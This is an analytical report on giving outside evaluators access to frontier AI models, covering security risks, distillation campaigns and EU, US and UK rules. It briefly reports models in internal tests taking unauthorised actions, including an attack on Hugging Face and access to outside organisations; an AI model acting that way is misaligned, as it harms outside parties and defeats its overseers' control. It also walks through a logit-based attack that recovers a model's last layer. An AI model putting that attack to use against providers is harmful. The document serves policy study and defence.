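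None of these cases involved an evaluator testing a closed model through an API. The LLaMA leak is the closest, but an API would have prevented it because the researchers would not have received the weights. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is harder to prevent than the theft of a file.

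The misuse argument is strongest for helpful-only models. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to plan a cyberattack. A thief with an honest evaluator's password could do the same. There is demand for unguarded models. In 2023 someone fine-tuned an open model on material about malware and offered it to criminals as WormGPT.

However, most documented misuse of closed models involves ordinary products. Hurel and colleagues cite a criminal who used Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all but one of which used its less powerful models. In the worst known incidents in tests with reduced safeguards, which occurred in UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's internal hacking test,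 the models themselves took actions that nobody had authorised. Better isolation of the tests might have helped, but vetting the testers would not have.

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testing also takes up the time of staff who know how to set up safeguards, and that longer tests cost more and could delay releases, but they give no figures. The concern about delay is plausible. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra roughly two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a 20-business-day test would have taken up much of the time between the two releases.

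Protecting a company's reputation is a poor reason to limit access, because evaluations are meant to produce accurate findings about a model's safety, including embarrassing ones. Trade secrets are a better reason, since a leak helps competitors. When a company insists on approving an evaluator's report, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting its trade secrets or its reputation.

### Recovering a layer from its scores

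The best-documented technical risk is that the numbers an API returns can reveal parts of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these outputs to work out the exact size of one part of several OpenAI models, and recovered that part's weights for two of them.

A language model's last layer takes a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The last layer is a matrix, **W**, with one row per token and one column per number in the hidden vector. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while hidden vectors in models of that period typically had a few thousand numbers, so the list of scores is much longer than the hidden vector.

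Suppose a toy model has four tokens, a hidden vector of two numbers, and a row of two numbers for each token. To get a token's score, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching number in the token's row and adds the results. If the hidden vector is (3, 1) and the row for "fish" is (1, 1), "fish" scores 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4.

| Token | Row of **W** | Scores for hidden vector (1, 2) | Scores for hidden vector (3, 1) | Scores for hidden vector (5, 0) |
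|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An attacker sees only the three columns of scores. The third column equals twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The attacker can therefore conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers, even though each column has four scores.

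The attacker collects the scores in a matrix **Q** = **WH**, where the columns of **H** are the unknown hidden vectors. The rank of **Q** is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others. It can't exceed the hidden width, and it reaches that width once the attacker has enough varied prompts.

The first two columns also reveal most of the last layer. Their rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which equal the rows of **W** multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix, **G**, that the attacker doesn't know. The multiplication preserves relationships between tokens. For example, the row for "fish" is still the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog".

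The attacker can't find **G** from the scores. A model with the last layer **WG** and hidden vectors **G**⁻¹**h** would give the same scores as the real one, since **WG** × **G**⁻¹**h** = **Wh**, so the attacker recovers the layer only "up to a transformation". *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how an attacker can restrict **G** to rotations and reflections by using the fact that models usually rescale their hidden vectors to lie on a sphere.

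Computers round their numbers, so in a real model no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues instead measured how much the scores varied in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. For five of six models with public weights, the estimate was within one of the true hidden width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768. The team then looked inside the model and found that it used only 757 directions, as the attack had indicated.

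With OpenAI's permission, the team tried the attack on five of its commercial models. It found the hidden width of all five, and OpenAI confirmed the numbers. Recovering the last layer cost about $4 for a small model called ada and $12 for a larger one, babbage. Finding the width cost $200 for one version of GPT-3.5 and $800 for another. The team did not extract those two models' last layers, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. At OpenAI's request, it kept their widths secret.

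The attack recovers only a model's last layer. In LLaMA 7B, that layer has 32,000 × 4,096 = 131 million parameters, or about 2% of the model's roughly 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the last one. The hidden width does roughly indicate a model's size, which OpenAI and Google had chosen not to publish.

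### What providers restricted

On the commercial APIs, the attack depended on the logit bias setting, which lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The attack was about ten times cheaper when the API also returned log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues suggested removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or refusing requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. A provider could also add noise to the scores or pad the last layer so that the model looked wider than it was.

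Before the paper came out, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper describes the changes only as similar to the defences it proposes. OpenAI had already introduced a comparable restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that returns the prompt along with the answer. The combination was useful to testers because it let them score text they supplied.

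This attack is a weak reason to withdraw log-probabilities altogether, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra and Google for its Gemini 3 models. Some versions worked without log-probabilities, and every version that worked on commercial APIs needed logit bias, so a provider could have blocked those versions by removing logit bias while still giving testers the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings could leak scores, and log-probabilities may also help a rival train a copy of the model. Neither risk is a strong reason to refuse log-probabilities to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and whose requests the developer can count.

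### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can benefit from a stronger model without having its weights by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling those models.

In early 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models through automated queries. A year later it told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

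Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail that February. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many of the requests came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

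In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September, it had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026). Some of the companies had also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which limits on their own accounts could not have prevented.

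Anthropic based its February accusations on internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, which outsiders can't check. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures did not measure how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

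Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, rejected the accusation against Alibaba. He told Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) that distillation was a common industry technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. His response disputes Anthropic's motives more than its evidence. The accounts and traffic are fairly well documented, but it is much less clear how much the copied answers improved any particular model.

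### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

The companies copying Claude particularly wanted its reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. An API that returned the raw chain of thought would have given them that reasoning directly. Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to hide it from the public, even though this deprives outside researchers of one of the best ways to see why a model misbehaved.

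The case for hiding raw chains of thought from evaluators is weaker. Developers can't distinguish copying from safety testing by volume alone. Most copying campaigns were far larger than a safety test, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were only 15 times the 10,000 runs that Apollo used for one task on GPT-6 Astra. However, a developer knows who its evaluators are, and it can keep the transcripts on its own servers if it is worried about where they might end up. Four leading developers have already shown METR raw chains of thought, so they evidently considered the risk manageable.

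Measures against copying can also spoil safety tests. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one ability, but benchmarks also fit this pattern. The three US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying. If a provider did this to a researcher by mistake, the researcher could unknowingly publish a score for a weakened model.

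Anthropic has built a similar hidden safeguard. According to Claude Fable 5's safety document, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the model would give less effective help with developing advanced AI, and users would not be told. The methods included changing the prompt and altering the model's activations, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its safeguards against distillation were visible from the start, and after complaints Anthropic agreed to make this one visible too. Visible safeguards are better for testers, but they also let people who are copying a model know when to switch accounts. A provider that wants to keep its countermeasures secret could exempt registered evaluators from them.

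### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to match each kind of access with the risks it creates. They consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and evaluators, and held three workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access helps an attack. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" that the access makes it meaningfully easier, and "low" that the access contributes only a little. A dash means that there is no rating.

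| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weapon use | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
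| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Chips and servers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"Capability reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built its model to build a similar one. "Weapon use" covers any real-world harm, including cyberattacks and disinformation.

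The matrix is more useful than a single scale from black-box to white-box access because it lets a developer address the particular risk of each request. Access to activations could help someone steal the model, so the developer might limit how much data leaves its servers. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could remove the model's safeguards, so the developer might delete the altered version after the test. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access.

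The ratings are expert opinions, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They cover how much each kind of access would help an attacker, but not how likely a vetted evaluator is to become an attacker. The matrix also leaves out harm caused by the model itself, because the study concentrates on human attackers and accidents. A developer that used only this matrix to plan a hacking test could miss the kind of failure behind the incidents with Mythos 5 and OpenAI's models.

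Part of the study's summary doesn't quite match its table. The summary lists questions and answers, along with evaluation results, as the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, but each has one "high" rating in the table and configuration has none.

### Countermeasures and their effect on testing

Hurel et al. and Charnock et al. recommend many of the same protections, most of them borrowed from other industries. The easiest to adopt control who can use the access. A developer can screen an evaluator's staff, check the organisation's security before giving it access, require physical security keys, and set accounts to expire when the test is due to end. These measures barely affect the test unless it overruns and the account expires before the evaluator has finished.

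Audit trails record who connected, which files they opened and what they did, which helps a developer investigate a leak. But a full log of an evaluator's session would also contain the evaluator's secret test questions, so it conflicts with zero data retention. As a compromise, the developer could log the time, the account and the amount of text, but not the text itself. It could then detect bulk data extraction, but not a single request to a helpful-only model for a dangerous recipe.

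Secure rooms are better suited to reviewing documents than to testing models. In banking and medicine, inspectors routinely read sensitive records on the company's premises, sometimes with an escort and without their own connected devices. An AI evaluator could read training records in the same way. OpenAI's embedded assessments are the closest thing to a trial of this approach in AI, and they have only just begun.

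Enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, could keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer and the model's weights secret from the evaluator. The developer loads its model into the enclave, the evaluator loads its questions, and only the results they have agreed on come out. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.

OpenMined's small pilots and Cai and colleagues' single-chip test have shown that the idea works, but not what it would cost to protect a leading model spread across many chips, especially if the evaluator also wanted gradients.

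Another approach is to answer questions about private data without revealing the data. If an evaluator wants to know how many of a model's training documents describe a certain virus, the developer could count them and add a small random number to the result. This is the idea behind differential privacy, which adds enough noise that nobody can tell from the answer whether any one document was in the collection. The evaluator could still tell whether there were 50 such documents or 50,000, but the noise would hide a single document planted to create a backdoor.

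Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the noise by letting the developer prove an exact statement about its training data. But privacy-preserving tools are slow and still too laborious to operate for developers to rely on them at scale, according to Charnock and colleagues.

These protections also add to the developer's costs. Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical controls to developers alone, and most of the others to both sides. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could save time by appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms instead of negotiating new ones.

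### What vetted access for cyber defenders shows

Developers already give some outsiders models with fewer safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of security researchers and lets them use more permissive models for defensive work. In April Anthropic began giving selected organisations its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software. Developers can presumably vet outside testers of AI models too.

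Vetting users is a good answer to the misuse argument, because the companies judged it safer than refusing everyone or trusting everyone. Evaluators should often be easier to vet than defenders, because there are far fewer of them and developers have worked with several for years.

Access programmes for cyber defenders are a weaker answer to the other concerns. Defenders need a model's answers but not its activations, gradients or training data, so these programmes provide little evidence that a company can safely share a model's internals. Hurel and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's programme covers only cybersecurity. A network defender can prove that an employer has authorised the work, but a researcher studying whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may have no equivalent proof.

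Vetting also gets harder as a programme grows. When Anthropic described the copying campaigns in February, it said that people setting up fraudulent accounts had most often exploited its access routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. If one in every 100 members is wrongly admitted, a programme with 1,000 members would have about ten impostors. Ten may be tolerable if members get free credits and an ordinary model, but even one impostor with a helpful-only model could be too many if the subject is biological weapons. A programme for 20 established organisations could check each one much more thoroughly.

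Even a trusted organisation can't count on access. Anthropic didn't let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although UK AISI had already tested Mythos 5 with that model's cyber safeguards off. Difficulty verifying UK AISI's identity therefore can't have been the obstacle.

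## Access that governments can require

Anthropic could withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026 because no British law required it to provide the model. Since August 2, 2026, however, EU law has allowed the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose AI models and to fine companies that refuse.

### Article 92 of the AI Act

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act empowers the Commission, acting through its AI Office, to evaluate AI models. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a company is meeting its duties under the Act, but only if the information the office gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This second ground covers only models that the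 Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk.

For either purpose, the Commission can request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, which may make access to the model unnecessary.

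*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) distinguishes three powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, Article 92 lets it test models, and Article 93 lets it request corrective measures. Suppose a company reports that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen. The AI Office could ask for the test results under Article 91 and find that the model had refused most of the questions. It could then test a helpful-only version under Article 92 and, if that version gave dangerous answers, ask for stronger safeguards under Article 93.

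### What the Commission can ask for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation names six forms of access without defining them, so the uses in the table are only examples.

| Form of access | What an evaluator could do with it |
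|---|---|
| APIs | Send test questions and score the answers |
| Internal access | Use the models and tools that the company's staff use |
| Source code | Read how the safeguards and serving software work |
| Model weights | Run, fine-tune and take apart the model |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which model and settings customers receive |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state during use | Read activations and change them as the model answers |

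The list isn't exhaustive. Access can include every level that the company gives its own employees, and more. OpenAI's embedded assessors were promised similar access but didn't get it, whereas the Commission can insist on it. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, however, so the Commission would struggle to justify taking a model's weights to check something it could settle with a few hundred prompts.

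Each decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including a time limit. It can also set minimum standards for performance, latency (how long an answer takes) and throughput (how much work the system handles in a given time). These standards address a familiar complaint about rate limits, because a company could technically give access by supplying only a slow endpoint. If a test needs 30,000 answers and each takes two minutes, an endpoint that handles one request at a time would need about 42 days, while one that handles 50 at once would finish in 20 hours.

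Companies must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. They must provide access without undue delay and by the deadline, but they can request an extension before the deadline if they give good reasons. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation.

The Commission can require a company to turn off logging of the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The law therefore lets the evaluator decide when keeping test questions secret should take priority over keeping an audit trail.

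A dishonest company could still put a better-behaved model behind the Commission's endpoint. Access to the hosting infrastructure could expose this, but only if the Commission asked for it and had staff who could check what was running.

One provision that could matter for monitoring applies when a company shares information with the Commission in real time or nearly so, through an API or similar means. The Commission sets the method and duration, and can first invite the company to suggest alternatives. A feed of confirmed incidents could give the Commission some of the real-time information that outsiders lack. However, the provision appears in an article about how to send documents to the Commission. It covers how a feed would work but doesn't clearly create a separate right to demand one.

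### Experts, secrets and fines

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's procurement rules.

The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources when it judges whether an expert is independent, as well as contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The best-known evaluators may have trouble with this test, because METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have current arrangements with OpenAI. A contract with OpenAI counts even if the Commission wants the evaluator to examine a Google model. The regulation only requires the Commission to consider such ties, so they may not rule an evaluator out. If the Commission applied the test strictly, it would exclude many of the people who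 have worked with unreleased models before.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the company, in its objection, "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the person doesn't meet the criteria, if the expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if their security fails.

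Companies that refuse access risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft had allowed 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The company can see the documents the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the internal papers of the Commission and other authorities, but they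 can't pass on what they read.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step, such as a request for access, restarts that period. If a company gave misleading information in March 2027 and the Commission asked for access to its model in March 2030, the deadline would move from 2032 to 2035. It could never move past March 2037, except by the length of any proceedings in the EU's Court of Justice.

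All this could take far longer than the few months between one leading model and the next, so the power to act urgently may matter more than the fines. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the law.

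### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got more questions, about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

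In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that information requests had covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the two companies received requests after the AI Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

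As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a decision demanding access to a model under Article 92. This is unsurprising after four months, since the AI Office normally has to find written answers inadequate before it can test a model for compliance. In September, a Commission spokesman mentioned the strongest sanctions, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

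*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted the questions. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, but the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. Under a recital, which guides courts without binding them, the duties should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a research test meets these conditions. The Commission could reply that a model which breaks into another organisation's systems has affected people outside the company, or that testing is an essential step towards a product. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume that models they never release fall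 outside the Act.

How useful Article 92 is will depend on when the Commission's power begins. If that power begins only when a product goes on sale in Europe, the Commission will get access after the decisions that outside testing is supposed to inform.

Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. If each assessment took six people, as Apollo's at OpenAI does, the unit could handle six at once, with nobody left to read the replies from dozens of companies. Outside experts could help, if enough of them pass the independence test.

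Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena. She argues that access alone isn't enough, because companies still choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling companies how to make them. A regulator with full access to a model could still have trouble showing that a company tested it too little if no rule specifies how much testing is enough.

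### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills that gap. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

Signatories to the code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to testing the models themselves. The two main exceptions are when a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when the company searched early for qualified evaluators but couldn't find any. Evaluators should get appropriate access to the model and enough information and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

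The word "appropriate" leaves much to the company's judgment. A tester looking for hidden deception might consider activations essential, while the developer might think the chain of thought is enough. The time allowance of 20 days is clearer, and Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are guidance and OpenAI can point to other tests, but the shortfall is an obvious thing for the AI Office to ask about.

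Signatories of the code also promise that, after release, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days.

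These promises amount to a limited safe harbour of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. The promises are hard to reconcile with contracts that let a developer withhold approval of a paper indefinitely. But the company selects the evaluators, and a rejected applicant or a silenced evaluator can't enforce the code in court. They can only complain to the AI Office, which has opened complaint and whistleblower channels, according to Mätzler.

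Under the code, the company picks the evaluators and negotiates their access, and the evaluators may publish what they find. The Commission decides both itself under Article 92, but the experts it picks owe it confidentiality, so the public may learn more from a cooperative company's outside testers than from an official evaluation.

### No right for academics to apply

Article 92 mentions only the AI Office, the Commission and the experts it appoints. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Kiswahili has no right under the article to request access to a model, or to make the Commission request it. The researcher could answer an open call for experts, but would then work on the Commission's questions.

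The EU treats social media differently. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give data to "vetted researchers". The application goes to a national regulator, which checks that researchers:

- belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the work
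- can keep the data secure
- need the data they ask for to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- will publish their results free of charge

If the researcher qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose another way to provide the data. The rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

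The same article gives researchers easier access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Digital Services Act, including obstructing this access.

The main dispute over safe harbours for AI researchers is who should do the vetting. Article 40 assigns vetting to a public body, which decides whether a researcher is genuine and whether the project is worthwhile. The company can't reject someone because it dislikes the research question. Applied to AI, the same procedure could let a researcher study how often chatbots mishandle conversations about suicide without relying on the developer's figures.

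Article 40's approach wouldn't transfer perfectly to AI testing. Platforms hand over existing records, whereas an AI tester may need a working model for weeks, on expensive chips, sometimes without its safeguards. A regulator could reasonably approve usage statistics for a hundred university teams and a helpful-only model for only two or three. Article 40 would apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, it covers data and gives no obvious right to test an unreleased model.

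### Agreements and promises in the United States

US federal testing of AI models depends on developers' consent. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and these were later renegotiated under President Trump. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements let the government evaluate models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026).

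On June 2, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), telling agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says that the section on this framework doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

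The 30-day maximum is about as long as the 20 business days that the code of practice suggests as a minimum. The framework is also much narrower than the code. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it even if it were unusually good at biology. The order also doesn't give independent safety researchers a way to get access, because the trusted partners' role is to help secure critical infrastructure.

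The government finalised the framework in August after meeting AI companies at the White House, but kept it private. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only selected companies that might take part would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Some secrecy about a test of hacking ability makes sense, but the reason for withholding the length of access or the rules on reporting results is less obvious. Without those terms, nobody outside can tell whether a company has complied with the arrangement.

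On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord. A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to implement the accord and may let the industry set up its own safety standards organisation (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

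The administration hasn't said how it will check that companies comply, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, so it may be poorly placed to do the checking. It has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so the public may not learn the result even if it tests a model thoroughly.

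State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report the extent to which they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none can meet the reporting requirement by saying so. The largest developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations of the act can bring penalties of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

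In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of a government department and has about eight times CAISI's budget, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model. It tests by agreement with developers, which can set conditions or decline. Successive governments have discussed putting developers' commitments into law. Until Parliament does so, the institute's main leverage is that developers value its expertise and want good relations with the British government.

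## Contents of a common standard

The EU's code of practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access, and UK AISI gets whatever a developer agrees to give it. Neither arrangement specifies exactly what a developer should build or how an evaluator can check it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, acknowledges that prescribed standards for outside assessments don't exist yet, so evaluators design their tests differently and the results are hard to compare.

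### What the existing proposals settle

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager analysed published safety research in 2023 and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. Some had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access. Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with these features, beyond ordinary sampling:

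- clear information about the model, including its size and training data
- the model's raw scores for each token, and a choice of sampling methods
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning
- "model families", which are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Access to a model family would let a researcher check whether a fault appears only in larger models, or only after a certain kind of training. The recommended features don't include a minimum length of access or a right to publish. Bucknall and Trager would also reserve the features for "sufficiently trusted researchers", which leaves open who decides whom to trust.

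AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators must have "sufficient technical access" to assess what they are testing. They should also see system prompts, the company's own results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. Anyone can check whether the fine-tuning condition is met, but "sufficient" is harder to verify because a developer and an evaluator could honestly disagree about whether three days of access without log-probabilities was enough.

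Charnock and colleagues are more specific. Each of their access levels includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, how well the filters work | At least 20 business days |
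| AL2 | Log-probabilities, sampling methods, unfiltered fine-tuning, classifiers' responses | Sampling settings, detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

One proposal suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release that depends on the result. According to the proposal, developers could offer AL2 today.

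Few documented tests meet even AL1, mostly because they are too short. Charnock and colleagues derived the levels partly from what companies had already offered, and the EU code defines "best practice" by what model providers accept, so companies could lower the standard by offering less. For example, AL2 counts as the state of the art partly because OpenAI once provided log-probabilities, which it no longer offers for its strongest models.

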